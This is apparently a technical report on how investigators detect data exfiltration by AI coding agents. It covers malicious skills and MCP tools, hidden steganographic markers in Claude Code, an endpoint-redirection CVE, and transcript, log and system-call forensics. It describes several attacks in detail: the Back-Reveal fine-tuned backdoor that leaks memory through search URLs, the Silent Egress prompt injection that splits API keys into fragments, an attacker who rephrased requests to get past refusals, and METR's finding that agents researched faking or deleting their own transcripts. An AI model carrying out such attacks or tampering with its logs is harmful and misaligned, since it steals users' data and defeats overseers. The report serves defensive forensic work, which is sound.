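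The true number is probably higher. Liu and colleagues checked 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed. Of these, 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to work, which would mean about 80 missed attacks if the sample was representative. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test, and the paper does not establish how many of those would have done harm.

A single publisher produced 54.1% of the confirmed malicious skills, most of them near-identical imitations of well-known brands. Without that publisher, the rate of malicious skills would be 0.07%. The instruction file contained 84.2% of the flaws the researchers labelled, so a reviewer who reads only a skill's scripts would miss most of them.

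Three other studies from 2026 used different registries and methods. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) used a small language model to find the passages most likely to influence an agent and a larger one to assess them. *MalSkills* (2026) covered seven registries. The security company Snyk scanned skills from the ClawHub marketplace, and *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) explains how it counted the malicious ones.

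| Study | Skills scanned | How the researchers found malicious ones | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | Pattern search and GPT-5.2, then a sandbox, then two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | Two language models, then two reviewers | 131 | 0.10% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | Automated detector, then two reviewers | 400 | About 0.27% |
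| Snyk | 3,984 | Automated detectors, then human review | 76 | 1.9% |

These shares do not form a trend. Snyk counted copies of one skill under different authors as separate cases, in a marketplace where attackers often upload many skills at once. *MalSkillBench* (2026) concludes that the 703 malicious skills it collected from ClawHub came mostly from a few large campaigns. Reviewers don't always agree on what counts as malicious. Of the 359 flagged skills that Etteib and colleagues reviewed, 121 remained in dispute. The studies measure shares of what the marketplaces offer, which may differ greatly from what developers install.

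Existing scanners offer limited protection. In a comparison by Etteib and colleagues, NVIDIA's SkillSpector caught 13 of 65 confirmed malicious skills and Cisco's scanner caught 10, while the researchers' own system caught 62. The comparison favours their system because the sample came from skills that their methods had flagged.

### Local and remote tools

A local tool runs on the developer's machine, while a remote tool runs on somebody else's server and the harness reaches it over the internet. The two can look the same to the model, but an investigator can inspect far more of a local tool.

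| What the investigator wants to know | Local tool | Remote tool |
|---|---|---|
| What the code does | Readable in the installed files, though it may be hard to follow | Unknown, unless the publisher releases the code and actually runs that version |
| Which files it opens | Visible in operating-system records | None on the user's machine; files on the server are out of view |
| Where it sends data | Visible in the machine's traffic | Only the connection to the server is visible |
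| What it exchanges with the model | Description, arguments and results | Description, arguments and results |
| Whether an old version behaved differently | Testable with a saved copy | Usually not testable after the server changes |

A reviewer with access to the code can compare what a tool does with its description. Liu and colleagues found undocumented functions in 73.2% of the malicious skills. A mismatch is only a reason to look further, because it can also come from outdated documentation, as *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) points out. Process records can then show actions that a local tool takes on its own.

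One advantage of a remote tool is that it cannot open files on the developer's disk by itself. It receives what the harness sends, so a transcript with complete arguments should show nearly everything the tool received from the machine during its calls. But if the user has also given the tool access to an email account or a company database, it can take data from there without anything further passing through the machine.

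Many tools fall between the two types. CodeAudit AI ran locally, so Zargarov could read how it collected and sent the code but could not see what happened on its server.

Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* reports Noma Security's argument that MCP tools are easier to observe than skills because defenders can log the inputs and outputs of each call. But those logs may reveal little, since the inputs and outputs both looked normal in the postmark-mcp case. A remote server that copies every input and returns correct answers would pass any test that relies on its outputs.

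OX Security found that 67% of the MCP servers it analysed ran on infrastructure controlled by the publisher, so outsiders could not verify the code. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that some of the 15,465 public MCP servers in OX Security's index were on expired domains. Anyone who registers such a domain could receive requests from agents that still use the old address.

Remote servers can also disappear before anyone examines them. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 464 servers in one scan and could no longer reach 193 of them about three days later. An investigator who begins a week after an incident may have only the transcript and whatever traffic the developer's machine recorded.

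## Hidden behaviour in the vendor's software and in the model

A developer can refuse an extension or delete a rules file, but the vendor's program and the model come with the agent. Users are also least able to read these two parts.

### Why the vendor's program is hard to read

In August 2025, Claude Code was a large script for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and a patient programmer could still read it. Zechner (2025) reformatted the file, then found and deleted the function that blocked debugging, without the usual reverse-engineering tools. He also wrote claude-trace, a tool that records each request Claude Code makes to Anthropic's servers and each reply, including the system prompt and the tool definitions.

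Anthropic later replaced the script with a native executable. *Intercepting Prompt Injection at the Syscall Level* describes how this change broke a tool for checking the files that Claude Code reads. The executable still contains JavaScript, but it is minified, with short, meaningless names in place of the original ones. Reading it is still possible but takes more time and skill.

Even a readable program doesn't contain the finished prompt, because the harness builds it at run time from parts such as the date and the user's email address. An investigator who wants to know what the model received therefore has to record the request itself. A Chinese-language analysis, *抓包逆向分析智能体运行时*, reproduces a request from version 2.1.89 in which the system prompt has three blocks: a line of billing information that includes the program's version, a statement that the model is Claude Code, and the main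 instructions. The request also carries identifiers for the device and the session.

The program can also change its behaviour without an update, through server-side flags, which are named settings whose values it fetches from the vendor. Software companies often use them to try a feature on a few customers or to switch off a faulty one. According to Antunovic's *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel*, Claude Code makes a request to Anthropic when it starts, inserts the reply into its system prompt, saves the result on disk, and refreshes its flags about every 60 seconds during a session. This account comes from a company blog and starts from a Hacker News discussion, so it is weaker evidence than a recorded request. Antunovic does not call the mechanism a vulnerability in the traditional sense.

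Flags make old sessions hard to reconstruct. Two developers with identical copies of the program can get different behaviour if the vendor has set their flags differently. An investigator who reinstalls last month's version runs it with today's flags. A hash of the program therefore identifies the code on the machine but not which parts of it were active.

### The markers in Claude Code

At the end of June 2026, a web developer known as Thereallo inspected Claude Code for privacy reasons and found a function that altered the sentence giving the date in the system prompt. Thereallo explains in *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests* (2026) that this sentence normally read something like "Today's date is 2026-06-30." Under certain conditions, the program replaced the apostrophe with a similar character, or the hyphens with slashes. This is steganography, which means hiding a message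 inside something that looks ordinary.

In version 2.1.196, the program worked as follows:

1. It read `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, the setting that names the server for model requests. If the setting was empty or named Anthropic's own server, the program wrote the normal date and did nothing more.
2. If the setting named another server, the program compared that server's name with a list of domains and with eleven keywords, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu", that refer to Chinese AI companies.
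3. It checked whether the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi.
4. It wrote the results into the date sentence, which went out with the rest of the prompt.

The apostrophe encoded the result of step 2.

| Name of the custom server | Apostrophe in "Today's" |
|---|---|
| No match | The ordinary one, U+0027 |
| On the domain list | U+2019 |
| Contains a lab keyword | U+02BC |
| Both | U+02B9 |

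A Chinese time zone changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. Four apostrophe characters and two date formats give eight combinations, enough to encode three yes-or-no answers in each request. The marker was a covert signal about the user's connection, which is much less serious than the theft of code. It contained no source code, files or server name.

The classification was also rough. The domain list included large Chinese companies and services that resell access to Claude, but one entry was just `cn`. Because the program accepted subdomains, any server with an address ending in .cn matched, whoever owned it. The keyword test searched the whole name, so a European company's internal server named "deepseek-test" would have matched too.

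Thereallo found this by reading the program. The two lists were encoded by combining each character with the number 91. Anyone with the program can reverse this, but it prevents someone who searches the file for "deepseek" from finding the list. Thereallo's copy had Anthropic's digital signature, dated 29 June, so nobody had added the function by tampering with the download.

The setting was empty on Thereallo's machine, so the program would have produced the normal date there. The published analysis therefore proves what the code would do but does not include a captured request containing a marker. Agentpedia, a weaker secondary source, reports that a second developer independently reproduced the finding.

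Recording a normal session would not have revealed the markers. Even setting `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to a recording program on the same machine would have met only the first condition, so the date would still have looked normal outside the two Chinese time zones. Investigators had to read the code to know which conditions to test.

### Who received the markers, and why they were there

The marker appeared only in requests to servers that Anthropic didn't run. It could reach Anthropic if such a server passed the prompt on unchanged, as a reseller of Claude might, but not if the server sent the prompt to another company's model. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* states that Anthropic could read the marker instantly. This is probably true in some cases, but nobody outside the company has shown that Anthropic did read it, and Thereallo offers this only as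 a likely explanation.

The signal may have been in the prompt because a reseller can drop an unfamiliar technical header, but has to pass on the system prompt for the agent to work normally.

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, confirmed the feature on X. He called it an experiment from March 2026 that was "meant to prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation". Distillation here means training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Anthropic does not offer its models in China and had accused several Chinese companies of using Claude's outputs in this way. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had been meaning to remove the feature for some time.

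The code fits this explanation, since it checks for resellers and AI labs and ignores anyone who connects directly to Anthropic. There was also a resale market. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found subscriptions that can cost $100 a month on sale for as little as $12.

The explanation leaves open whether Anthropic should have told users. Thereallo argues that the company could have sent the same information in a documented field and mentioned it in the release notes. Resellers could have removed that field, but Thereallo points out that they could defeat the hidden version just as easily once they knew about it, and that developers with legitimate gateways had no reason to look for it. Secrecy may have helped for a few months, but Anthropic lost trust among people who had broken no rules.

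It is unclear exactly when the check was introduced. The Decoder credits the discovery to a Reddit user, LegitMichel777, who traced the check back to version 2.1.91 of 2 April 2026 and found no mention of it in the release notes. Shihipar dated it to March. He said that the team had already merged a change removing the code, and that the next day's release would complete the rollback. Penligent's *Claude Code Backdoor, Hidden Tracker, What the Prompt Steganography Actually Did* gives the expected release date as 1 July and notes that Anthropic had published no technical account of the incident. Belanger and Agentpedia report that Anthropic removed the code.

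On 3 July Alibaba responded to the incident by banning its employees from using Claude Code at work. Its memo referred to "back-door risks", which is the wrong term because the code that Thereallo published gave nobody access to a user's machine. Alibaba's concern is easier to understand because a harness that can open files and run commands can send much more than a punctuation mark, as cereblab's work on the Grok Build uploads showed a few weeks later.

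### One setting decides who receives the session

The setting that activated the markers, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, also sets which server receives Claude Code's model requests, according to Anthropic's documentation. This function is more important because each request includes the conversation so far, so whoever runs that server can read every file the agent has opened in the session.

The server also generates the replies. If a reply contains a tool call, the harness treats it as coming from the model and runs it within the user's permissions. Whoever controls the endpoint could therefore run commands through an agent that doesn't ask for approval.

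Many companies have good reason to change the setting, because they send their developers' requests through a gateway, a server that checks or records requests before passing them to the model. But the gateway's log may be incomplete. Anthropic notes that Claude Code checks whether its "fast mode" is available by contacting `api.anthropic.com` directly, regardless of the setting, so the gateway doesn't log this request.

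The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks on the internet, published a diary entry on 31 August 2026 about what can happen when the endpoint belongs to a stranger. *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) summarised it. One of Ullrich's colleagues set up a honeypot, a decoy server for observing attackers, that imitated Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. The honeypot advertised a few ordinary models. After strangers discovered it, other people began connecting and asking for models it had never offered.

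According to Ullrich, somebody had found the server and advertised it to customers as access to a much better model, such as the latest version of Claude Opus. Then a real coding agent connected. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reports that the honeypot received the session history, file system output, working directories and a list of the tools on the user's machine. The honeypot did not trigger any of those tools, although a malicious operator could have tried to.

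The data that arrived is direct evidence of the exposure, but the resale is an inference from the requests. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) claims that developers direct agents to arbitrary servers every day, but gives no count. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes a similar case, in which an attacker using Codex accidentally sent an active session through one of the security company's decoys. The session revealed a scanner that the attacker had built to find exposed AI gateways, along with its results.

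The user in the SANS case had probably chosen the endpoint without knowing who ran it. In CVE-2026-21852, a flaw in Claude Code, a repository could make the choice instead. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the sequence:

1. An attacker puts a settings file in a repository and sets `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` to a server under the attacker's control.
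2. The user opens the repository in Claude Code, which reads the file.
3. Claude Code immediately sends requests to the attacker's server, before it asks whether the user trusts the repository.

Those requests could include the user's API key, the credential that identifies a customer to Anthropic. The theft required no command and no mistake by the model, and a "no" to the trust question would have come too late to prevent it.

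Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.0.65, and users with automatic updates had already received the fix when the advisory appeared on 21 January 2026. Donenfeld and Vanunu, who discovered the flaw, published the details on 25 February. GitHub rated the flaw medium severity (5.3 out of 10). MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) includes an assessment from 21 January that classes the attack as automatable and lists exploitation as "none", though this does not rule out exploitation after that date.

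The advisory, which GitLab reproduces, treats the requests sent before the trust question as the flaw. An investigator should still check which server is configured for sessions after the user accepts. The setting may be in a project file, the user's configuration or the terminal's environment. Security Arsenal recommends comparing the server address with a list of approved gateways, since a custom address alone is not a sign of an attack.

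### Behaviour trained into the model

A model can leak data even when the session has clean project files, an unmodified harness and the correct endpoint. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on new examples) can add a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Zhang and Pei built models with such a backdoor, using a method they call Back-Reveal (*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, 2026).

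Their imagined attacker takes a freely available model, fine-tunes it and publishes it as a specialist in some field. People download it and run it themselves, with one tool that reads stored details about the user and another that searches the web. The trigger is a combination of one to five ordinary words from the field, which can appear anywhere in a question. When they do, the model acts in this order:

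1. It calls the memory tool and receives details such as the user's name, location and earlier conversations.
2. It encodes these details and puts them in the web address of what looks like a search request.
3. The tool sends the request to the attacker's server, which returns relevant information.
4. The model uses the information to answer the user's question.

The user sees a helpful answer. Zhang and Pei taught the models this sequence with 2,500 examples per trigger, mixed with ordinary examples so that the models would behave normally otherwise.

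They tested three models in three fields: livestreaming, care for people with Alzheimer's disease, and the study of AI. For each combination of model, field and trigger length, they used 1,000 questions with the trigger and 5,000 general questions without it. They counted an attack as successful if the model called the memory tool and then sent a request to the attacker's server. All the personal data was invented, and the tests ran in a sandbox.

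| Model | Activated when the trigger was present | Activated without it, one-word trigger | Activated without it, longer triggers | Score on MT-Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 94.3–98.2% | 1.2% | 0.1–0.3% | 7.89, 7.82 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12B) | 95.2–98.6% | 1.0% | 0.1–0.3% | 8.05, 7.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 96.2–98.8% | 0.8% | 0.1–0.2% | 8.21, 8.14 |

Each model lost 0.9% of its score on MT-Bench, a general test of conversational ability. This is little more than the variation between repeated runs, so a user could not have noticed the backdoor from the quality of the answers.

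The rate of false activations may be higher in real use, because the 5,000 questions were general, whereas people who download a livestreaming assistant will mostly ask about livestreaming, often with some of the trigger words. False activations can also help an auditor find the hidden behaviour. At 0.1–0.3%, those 5,000 questions would have produced about 5 to 15 leaks, which a tester could see by recording the tool calls but would probably have missed entirely by reading only the answers.

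The attacker's server can also shape its replies so that the model draws out more personal details in later turns. Zhang and Pei estimate that a fully cooperative user would give away about 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns. If there is only a 50% chance at each turn that the user stays engaged and the trigger stays in the conversation, the estimate falls to 2.6. Both figures are calculated from the measured rates, and the researchers describe the higher one as an upper bound.

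Two common filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did little to stop the steering text, which got through the whole chain of checks in 86.7% and 81.2% of cases respectively. In these tests the filters examined only what the search returned, while the stolen data was in the outgoing request. Zhang and Pei recommend checking outgoing requests for long unreadable strings, limiting which servers the tools can contact, and preventing one sequence of calls from both reading private memory and contacting an arbitrary server. They did not test these measures.

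Back-Reveal shows that such a backdoor is feasible, but not that anyone has released one. Its models were general assistants, not coding agents. The method could plausibly work on coding agents, since they can also read private data and make network requests, but this would need testing. Developers who run a fine-tuned model from an unknown publisher would be the most exposed. The attack that Zhang and Pei describe does not apply to a vendor's own hosted model, because the attacker has no opportunity to retrain it.

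No configuration file would reveal the backdoor. The transcript could still contain the memory call and the outgoing request if the harness records full tool arguments. A test in a clean project would expose the backdoor only if the questions contained the trigger.

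## What agent transcripts and logs show

Coding agents usually save a detailed record of each session on the developer's disk. Claude Code and Codex both do this by default, so an investigator can often find out what the model requested and received even if nobody set up recording beforehand.

### What a session record contains

Claude Code stores its transcripts as JSONL, a text format with one structured record per line. According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, every line has its own identifier, the identifier of the preceding message, a timestamp, the working folder and the program's version. Both Claude Code and Codex can report approvals in a separate event log.

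| Part of the record | What it contains | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | The request | What the task was, and so which files it plausibly needed |
| Model's message | Text addressed to the user | What the model told the user |
| Tool call | The tool's name and arguments, such as a file path or command | What the model asked the harness to do |
| Tool result | File contents, command output or an error | What the model received, including any planted text |
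| Approval | Acceptance or rejection, and its source | Whether a person or a rule allowed the call |
| Token count | The number of text fragments the model read and wrote | Roughly how much text the model received |

In this format, tool results have the type "user", like the person's own messages, so filtering a transcript for user messages returns web pages and file contents along with what the person typed.

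Token counts can show that a transcript leaves out text. If the model received far more text than the visible conversation contains, the rest came from the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden parts. Every session includes some hidden text, so an investigator needs to compare the count with that of a clean session of the same version. Claude Code counts text reused from a cache separately, and those figures have to be added to get the total.

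Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) explains that child agents and compactions can spread one task's transcript over many files. In a compaction, the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary to make room for new text.

### What Claude Code and Codex record by default

Anthropic and OpenAI both document a local transcript and an optional stream of events. A company can send the events to its own monitoring server through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for such data. The table is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2026 and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* from June 2026.

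| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Local transcript | On, under `~/.claude/projects` | On, under `~/.codex` |
| Automatic deletion | After 30 days by default | Oldest history entries, if the user sets a size limit |
| Event stream | Off | Off |
| Prompts in the event stream | Length only, unless someone turns on the text | Length only, unless someone turns on the text |
| Tool results in the event stream | Tool name, duration, success and data sizes; arguments only on request | Duration, success and a snippet of the output |
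| Effect of a repository's settings on the event stream | Can turn it off, but not on or to another server | None |

Codex writes a separate file for each session in `~/.codex/sessions` (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Session Forensics*). Transcripts of sessions in the Claude Desktop app are an exception to Claude Code's 30-day limit and normally stay on the disk indefinitely.

The local transcripts reveal much more than the event stream. Anthropic warns that Claude Code stores them as plain text, including any password that a tool reads or a command prints. This makes the transcripts worth stealing, and an investigator who copies one also copies any secrets in it. SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) describes a tool that locates the files agents leave behind, and advises defenders to monitor those locations and consider limiting how long the files are kept.

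An administrator can add tool arguments to Claude Code's event stream. Claude Code then exports shell commands in full but cuts other argument values at 512 characters. In Invariant Labs' test, such a log would probably have kept only the start of the note that contained the stolen key.

Claude Code can also save the full text of each request to the model, including the system prompt, so an investigator can read the assembled prompt without an intercepting proxy. The saved requests omit the model's extended reasoning. They also cover only calls to the model, so they would not include an upload over a separate connection.

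### Reading a transcript for exfiltration

The following session is invented, and the table describes the commands instead of printing them.

| Line | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | User's message | Asks the agent to correct the date format on an invoice page |
| 2 | Tool call and result | Reads `src/invoice.ts` |
| 3 | Tool call and result | Reads `docs/setup.md`, which asks developers to send their configuration to a support address |
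| 4 | Tool call and result | Reads `.env`, which contains a database password |
| 5 | Tool call and result | Compresses `.env` and encodes it as text |
| 6 | Tool call and result | Sends the encoded text to the support address; the server accepts it |
| 7 | Tool calls and results | Edits `src/invoice.ts` and runs the tests, which pass |
| 8 | Model's final message | Reports that the date format is correct and the tests pass |

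Line 4 deserves attention because the date format doesn't depend on a database password, but it isn't proof by itself. Encoding is common in programming, but here the agent encoded a file that it could already read as text and didn't need for the task. Line 6 completes the transfer. The agent mentions none of this in its final message, but that alone means little because agents' summaries normally leave out most of their steps. The strongest evidence is that the same data passes through lines 4, 5 and 6.

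To find the cause, the investigator reads backwards from the transfer to the request in line 3. If no earlier line contained such a request, one might be in a tool description or another part of the prompt that the transcript omits, or the model itself might tend to make such transfers without being asked.

This session would look unremarkable in Claude Code's default event stream. A company's security team would see some file reads, an edit and a few successful shell commands, with their times and sizes but without file names or the destination.

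When Claude Code allows a call without asking the user, it records the source of the approval as "config". This could mean a project setting, the user's own rules, company policy or a permission the user gave earlier in the session, and the event does not specify which. Even a direct approval proves only that the user accepted what the confirmation window displayed, which may not be the complete call.

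### The Silent Egress experiment

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how often an agent's final answer reveals this kind of theft. The researchers, who work at eBay, built a simple assistant on Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, or weights. Each run followed the same steps:

1. The user asked for a summary of a web page.
2. The assistant automatically fetched a preview of the page and added its text to the prompt.
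3. The preview contained an instruction, presented as a routine system check, to make a web request that included the user's API key.
4. If the model complied, the request reached the researchers' server, and the assistant then answered the user.

The researchers put the instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text. The assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and the instruction asked for the key whole or in four fragments. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

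Data reached the server in 423 runs, or 88.1% (about 89% in the paper's abstract). In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the assistant never contacted the server. In 95% of the successful attacks, the final answer looked harmless, so checking only the answer would have missed them.

Every theft in the paper went through a tool call, so a transcript with full arguments would have contained the server's address and the key. The phrase "leak without a trace" in the paper's subtitle is true only of the agent's answer.

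#### Splitting the data

Splitting the key made the attack less reliable. If a run counts as a success when at least one request arrived, the rates for the individual combinations work out to 238 successes in 240 runs with the whole key and 185 in 240 with fragments. But splitting also made each request less conspicuous. The first request contained sensitive data in 96.7% of runs with the whole key and 26.3% of runs with fragments.

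Lan and colleagues also give a rate of 15.8% for fragments in the first three requests. This can't be right under their own definition, because the first three requests include the first one, so the rate must be at least 26.3%. Despite this error, the practical lesson is still to read all requests to one address together, because a four-character fragment looks like ordinary usage data by itself.

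#### Prompt-level and network-level defences

The researchers tested each defence in another 30 runs, with the instruction in the page's body, direct delivery and the whole key.

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A rule in the system prompt against following web content | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% |
| Both the rule and the tags | 56.7% |
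| A domain allowlist | 0% |
| A block on suspicious-looking addresses | 0% |
| A filter for words such as "password" in web addresses | 0% |
| A filter for random-looking strings in web addresses | 0% |

In the allowlist test, the model tried to send the key in every run, and the program blocked every attempt. The rule in the system prompt only reduced the number of attempts, because it relied on the model to obey it. However, the attacker's domain in the allowlist test was not on the list, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could send data through a compromised site that the list permits.

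The results for the two content filters are less convincing. With the filter for random-looking strings on, the model made no attempts. The paper suggests that the model avoided such strings because of the monitoring, but a filter that checks a request after the model has made it can't influence that request. Something else in the test may have stopped the attempts.

#### How far the results apply

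Lan and colleagues say they deliberately made the set-up favourable to the attacker. The API key was already in the prompt, so the model didn't have to find or open a file. The system prompt contained little more than the format for tool calls, and the study used only one small model. The researchers argue that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably, but they did not test any. Most models resisted the real attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed, which is evidence against this argument.

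The 88.1% figure is therefore a poor estimate for current coding agents. The finding about final answers probably applies more widely, because a summary of an agent's work seldom needs to list its web requests.

### Actions outside the harness

The transcript records only what passes through the harness. When the model runs a setup script, the transcript contains the command and whatever the script prints, but not the files the script opened or the servers it contacted, unless the script prints them. *Claude Code Session Logs as a Forensic Artifact* (2026), a practitioner's note, calls the transcript a record of "every action the agent took", which is a fair description of the tool calls but not of what a script does once it is running.

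The same limit applies to the setup script in Mozilla's demonstration, to postmark-mcp and to the tampered Claude Code extension. Hooks are a partial exception, because Claude Code's event stream can list them at the start of a session and report when they run. But if a hook contacts a web address, the stream does not include the address, even when the setting that adds tool arguments is on.

A transcript can prove that the model requested a transfer, but a transfer can also happen without appearing in it. Operating system records cover some of what the harness doesn't log.

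### Changes to the log

Anthropic states that file permissions are the only protection for local transcripts. Any program that runs with the user's permissions can therefore edit or delete the transcripts, including the agent's own shell commands and a malicious package. The identifiers that link the lines would help an investigator notice a missing line, but not a change to the text of a remaining line.

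Some agents have researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this when it investigated agents that had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face while working on a security benchmark. The agents did this research because they wrongly believed that the benchmark's scorer would check their transcripts.

A transcript may be missing for reasons other than tampering. Claude Code deletes old transcripts automatically, and users of either agent can turn local history off. An investigator should copy the files early and check the retention settings before treating a gap as suspicious.

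Sending events to a separate server protects the copies that have already arrived, because a program on the developer's machine can't change them there. But a repository's settings can switch off Claude Code's event stream (see the comparison of defaults) unless an administrator locks it on in managed settings. Codex ignores telemetry settings in project files.

### The model's own account

The model's final message is its own account of what it did. That account may be wrong because the model made a mistake, or because a planted instruction told it to conceal something, as in the attacks demonstrated by Pillar Security and Invariant Labs. The model's written reasoning and the summary it writes during a compaction may be wrong for the same reasons. An investigator who starts reading after a compaction sees only the model's summary of the earlier steps and should look for the original records.

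Tool calls are better evidence than the model's own account of what it did, because the harness acts on them. A call to send a file is a request that the harness received, even if the model later described it differently. The result of the call is only as reliable as the tool that returns it. Monitors that read a model's internal activity can also be used to check its account, but they are not part of a transcript.

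### Sessions recovered from an attacker's server

In 2026 a set of transcripts documented a series of break-ins in unusual detail. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, a report by researchers at the security company OpenAnalysis, describes how an attacker took over a server owned by a friend of theirs, installed complete copies of Claude Code and Codex on it, and used them to attack other organisations. The owner downloaded the attacker's working folder before cleaning the server.

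The folder contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, with the attacker's prompts, the tool calls and the model's reasoning. The researchers had Claude build a program to sort the sessions because there were so many. The sessions, tools and other files in the folder documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

The transcripts also showed how the attacker avoided refusals. The attacker presented the work as an authorised security test and rephrased requests in milder terms when a safety system flagged them. OALABS counted nine policy violations from Claude and one from Codex, while VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Codex refused several requests. The difference may arise because a model can decline a request in an ordinary reply without triggering a formal policy violation. If so, searching only for policy violations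 could miss many refusals.

The dates in the logs revealed an earlier break-in. The copy of Claude Code had belonged to a web developer, whose server the attacker broke into on 2 February 2026. On 16 February, the attacker copied the whole server to another machine, so the developer's harmless sessions were in the same folder as the attacker's. An investigator who attributed everything in that folder to one person would have attributed the attacks to the developer or the developer's website design to the attacker.

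These transcripts were so informative because the attacker was the user. The attacker typed the instructions and had the agents do most of the work through tool calls, so the harness recorded it. The attacker also left the logs on a server that somebody else controlled. The logs included job applications and, according to TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, revealed the attacker's identity and location.

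Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of prompt logs from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Hackers had exposed the logs online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Even the OALABS transcripts did not show what happened to the stolen data. The attacker asked the agents how to make money from it, and Claude estimated its value, but Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* notes that the logs did not confirm a sale or a ransom payment.

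## What file-access and process records show

Operating system records can show what a setup script did after the agent started it. They include which program acted and when, but not the user's request or the model's reply.

### System calls and the process tree

To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The table lists the calls that matter most for exfiltration, under their Linux names.

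| System call | What a recorder can save | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| `execve`, which starts a program | The program, its arguments, the user and the parent process | Why the program started |
| `openat2`, which opens a file | The file's path and the process that opened it | Whether the content went anywhere |
| `connect`, which opens a connection | The other machine's address and port | What the program sent |

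A running program is a process, and every process has a parent that started it. A recorder that saves these links can build a process tree. In Mozilla's demonstration of a harmful setup script, the tree would have contained the agent, the shell it opened, the script, and a second shell that the script started and that connected to the attacker's server. A process tree would have been much less useful against postmark-mcp, which stole emails through an ordinary connection to Postmark.

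Each major operating system has a usual way of collecting these events.

| System | Usual recorder | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | eBPF, which lets an administrator attach small programs to chosen points in the kernel | Whichever system calls the administrator chooses, including file opens and connections |
| macOS | Endpoint Security, Apple's interface for security products | Program starts and file activity; internet connections need another source |
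| Windows | Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool | Program starts, new files and, if someone switches it on, connections; not ordinary file reads |

The gap on Windows is serious because exfiltration starts with reading a file. An investigator has to turn on Windows's own file auditing for the folders in question. All of these recorders have to be running before the session starts. Otherwise, the investigator depends on whatever the program left on the disk.

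### Why it is hard to attribute an action

An agent that repairs a failing test reads source files, starts a shell, runs a compiler and connects to its vendor, and stealing a password file involves the same kinds of system calls. Agents also make many of these calls. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 521 events while an agent downloaded and built a single C project.

Several pieces of software can share one process. VS Code runs its extensions in a common host process, so an upload by an extension such as CodeAudit AI would appear under the same process as the other extensions' traffic. The host's digital signature identifies only the host's publisher, so it can't show which extension sent the data.

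An agent's activity can also continue outside its process tree. If the agent asks a running service, such as a container service or a scheduler, to start a program, the service becomes that program's parent. In a July 2026 case that the security company Elastic investigated, a tunnelling program called ngrok first ran under a shell and later under launchd, the macOS process that starts background services. A recorder that follows only the agent's descendants would have missed the later activity. To connect the two, an investigator would look for when one of the agent's descendants wrote the configuration file that launchd later used.

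The process tree can also point to the wrong program. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, used a coding agent to run tests of a detector. The detector attributed a tool server from one of the tests to that coding agent, which was the server's ancestor but had nothing to do with what the test was measuring. The researchers had to change how they started the tests. A developer who starts a program from a terminal inside an agent's session could cause the same confusion.

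### Connecting the model's replies to system calls

Zheng and colleagues built a tool, also called AgentSight, that links the model's instructions to what happened on the machine. It uses eBPF inside the encryption library to read the agent's messages to and from the model as plain text. It also uses eBPF in the kernel to record the system calls of the agent and its descendant processes.

AgentSight then matches each reply from the model with later system calls. It follows the process tree, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, and checks whether file names, web addresses or commands in the reply appear in the calls' arguments. Another language model judges whether the linked events fit the task.

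The researchers tried this on an agent told to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent read `/etc/passwd`, the list of user accounts on a Linux machine, and upload it to an outside server. The command looked like a necessary build step. AgentSight merged the 521 events, from opening the web page to the upload, into 37, and the observing model rated them as an attack with high confidence because they didn't fit the task.

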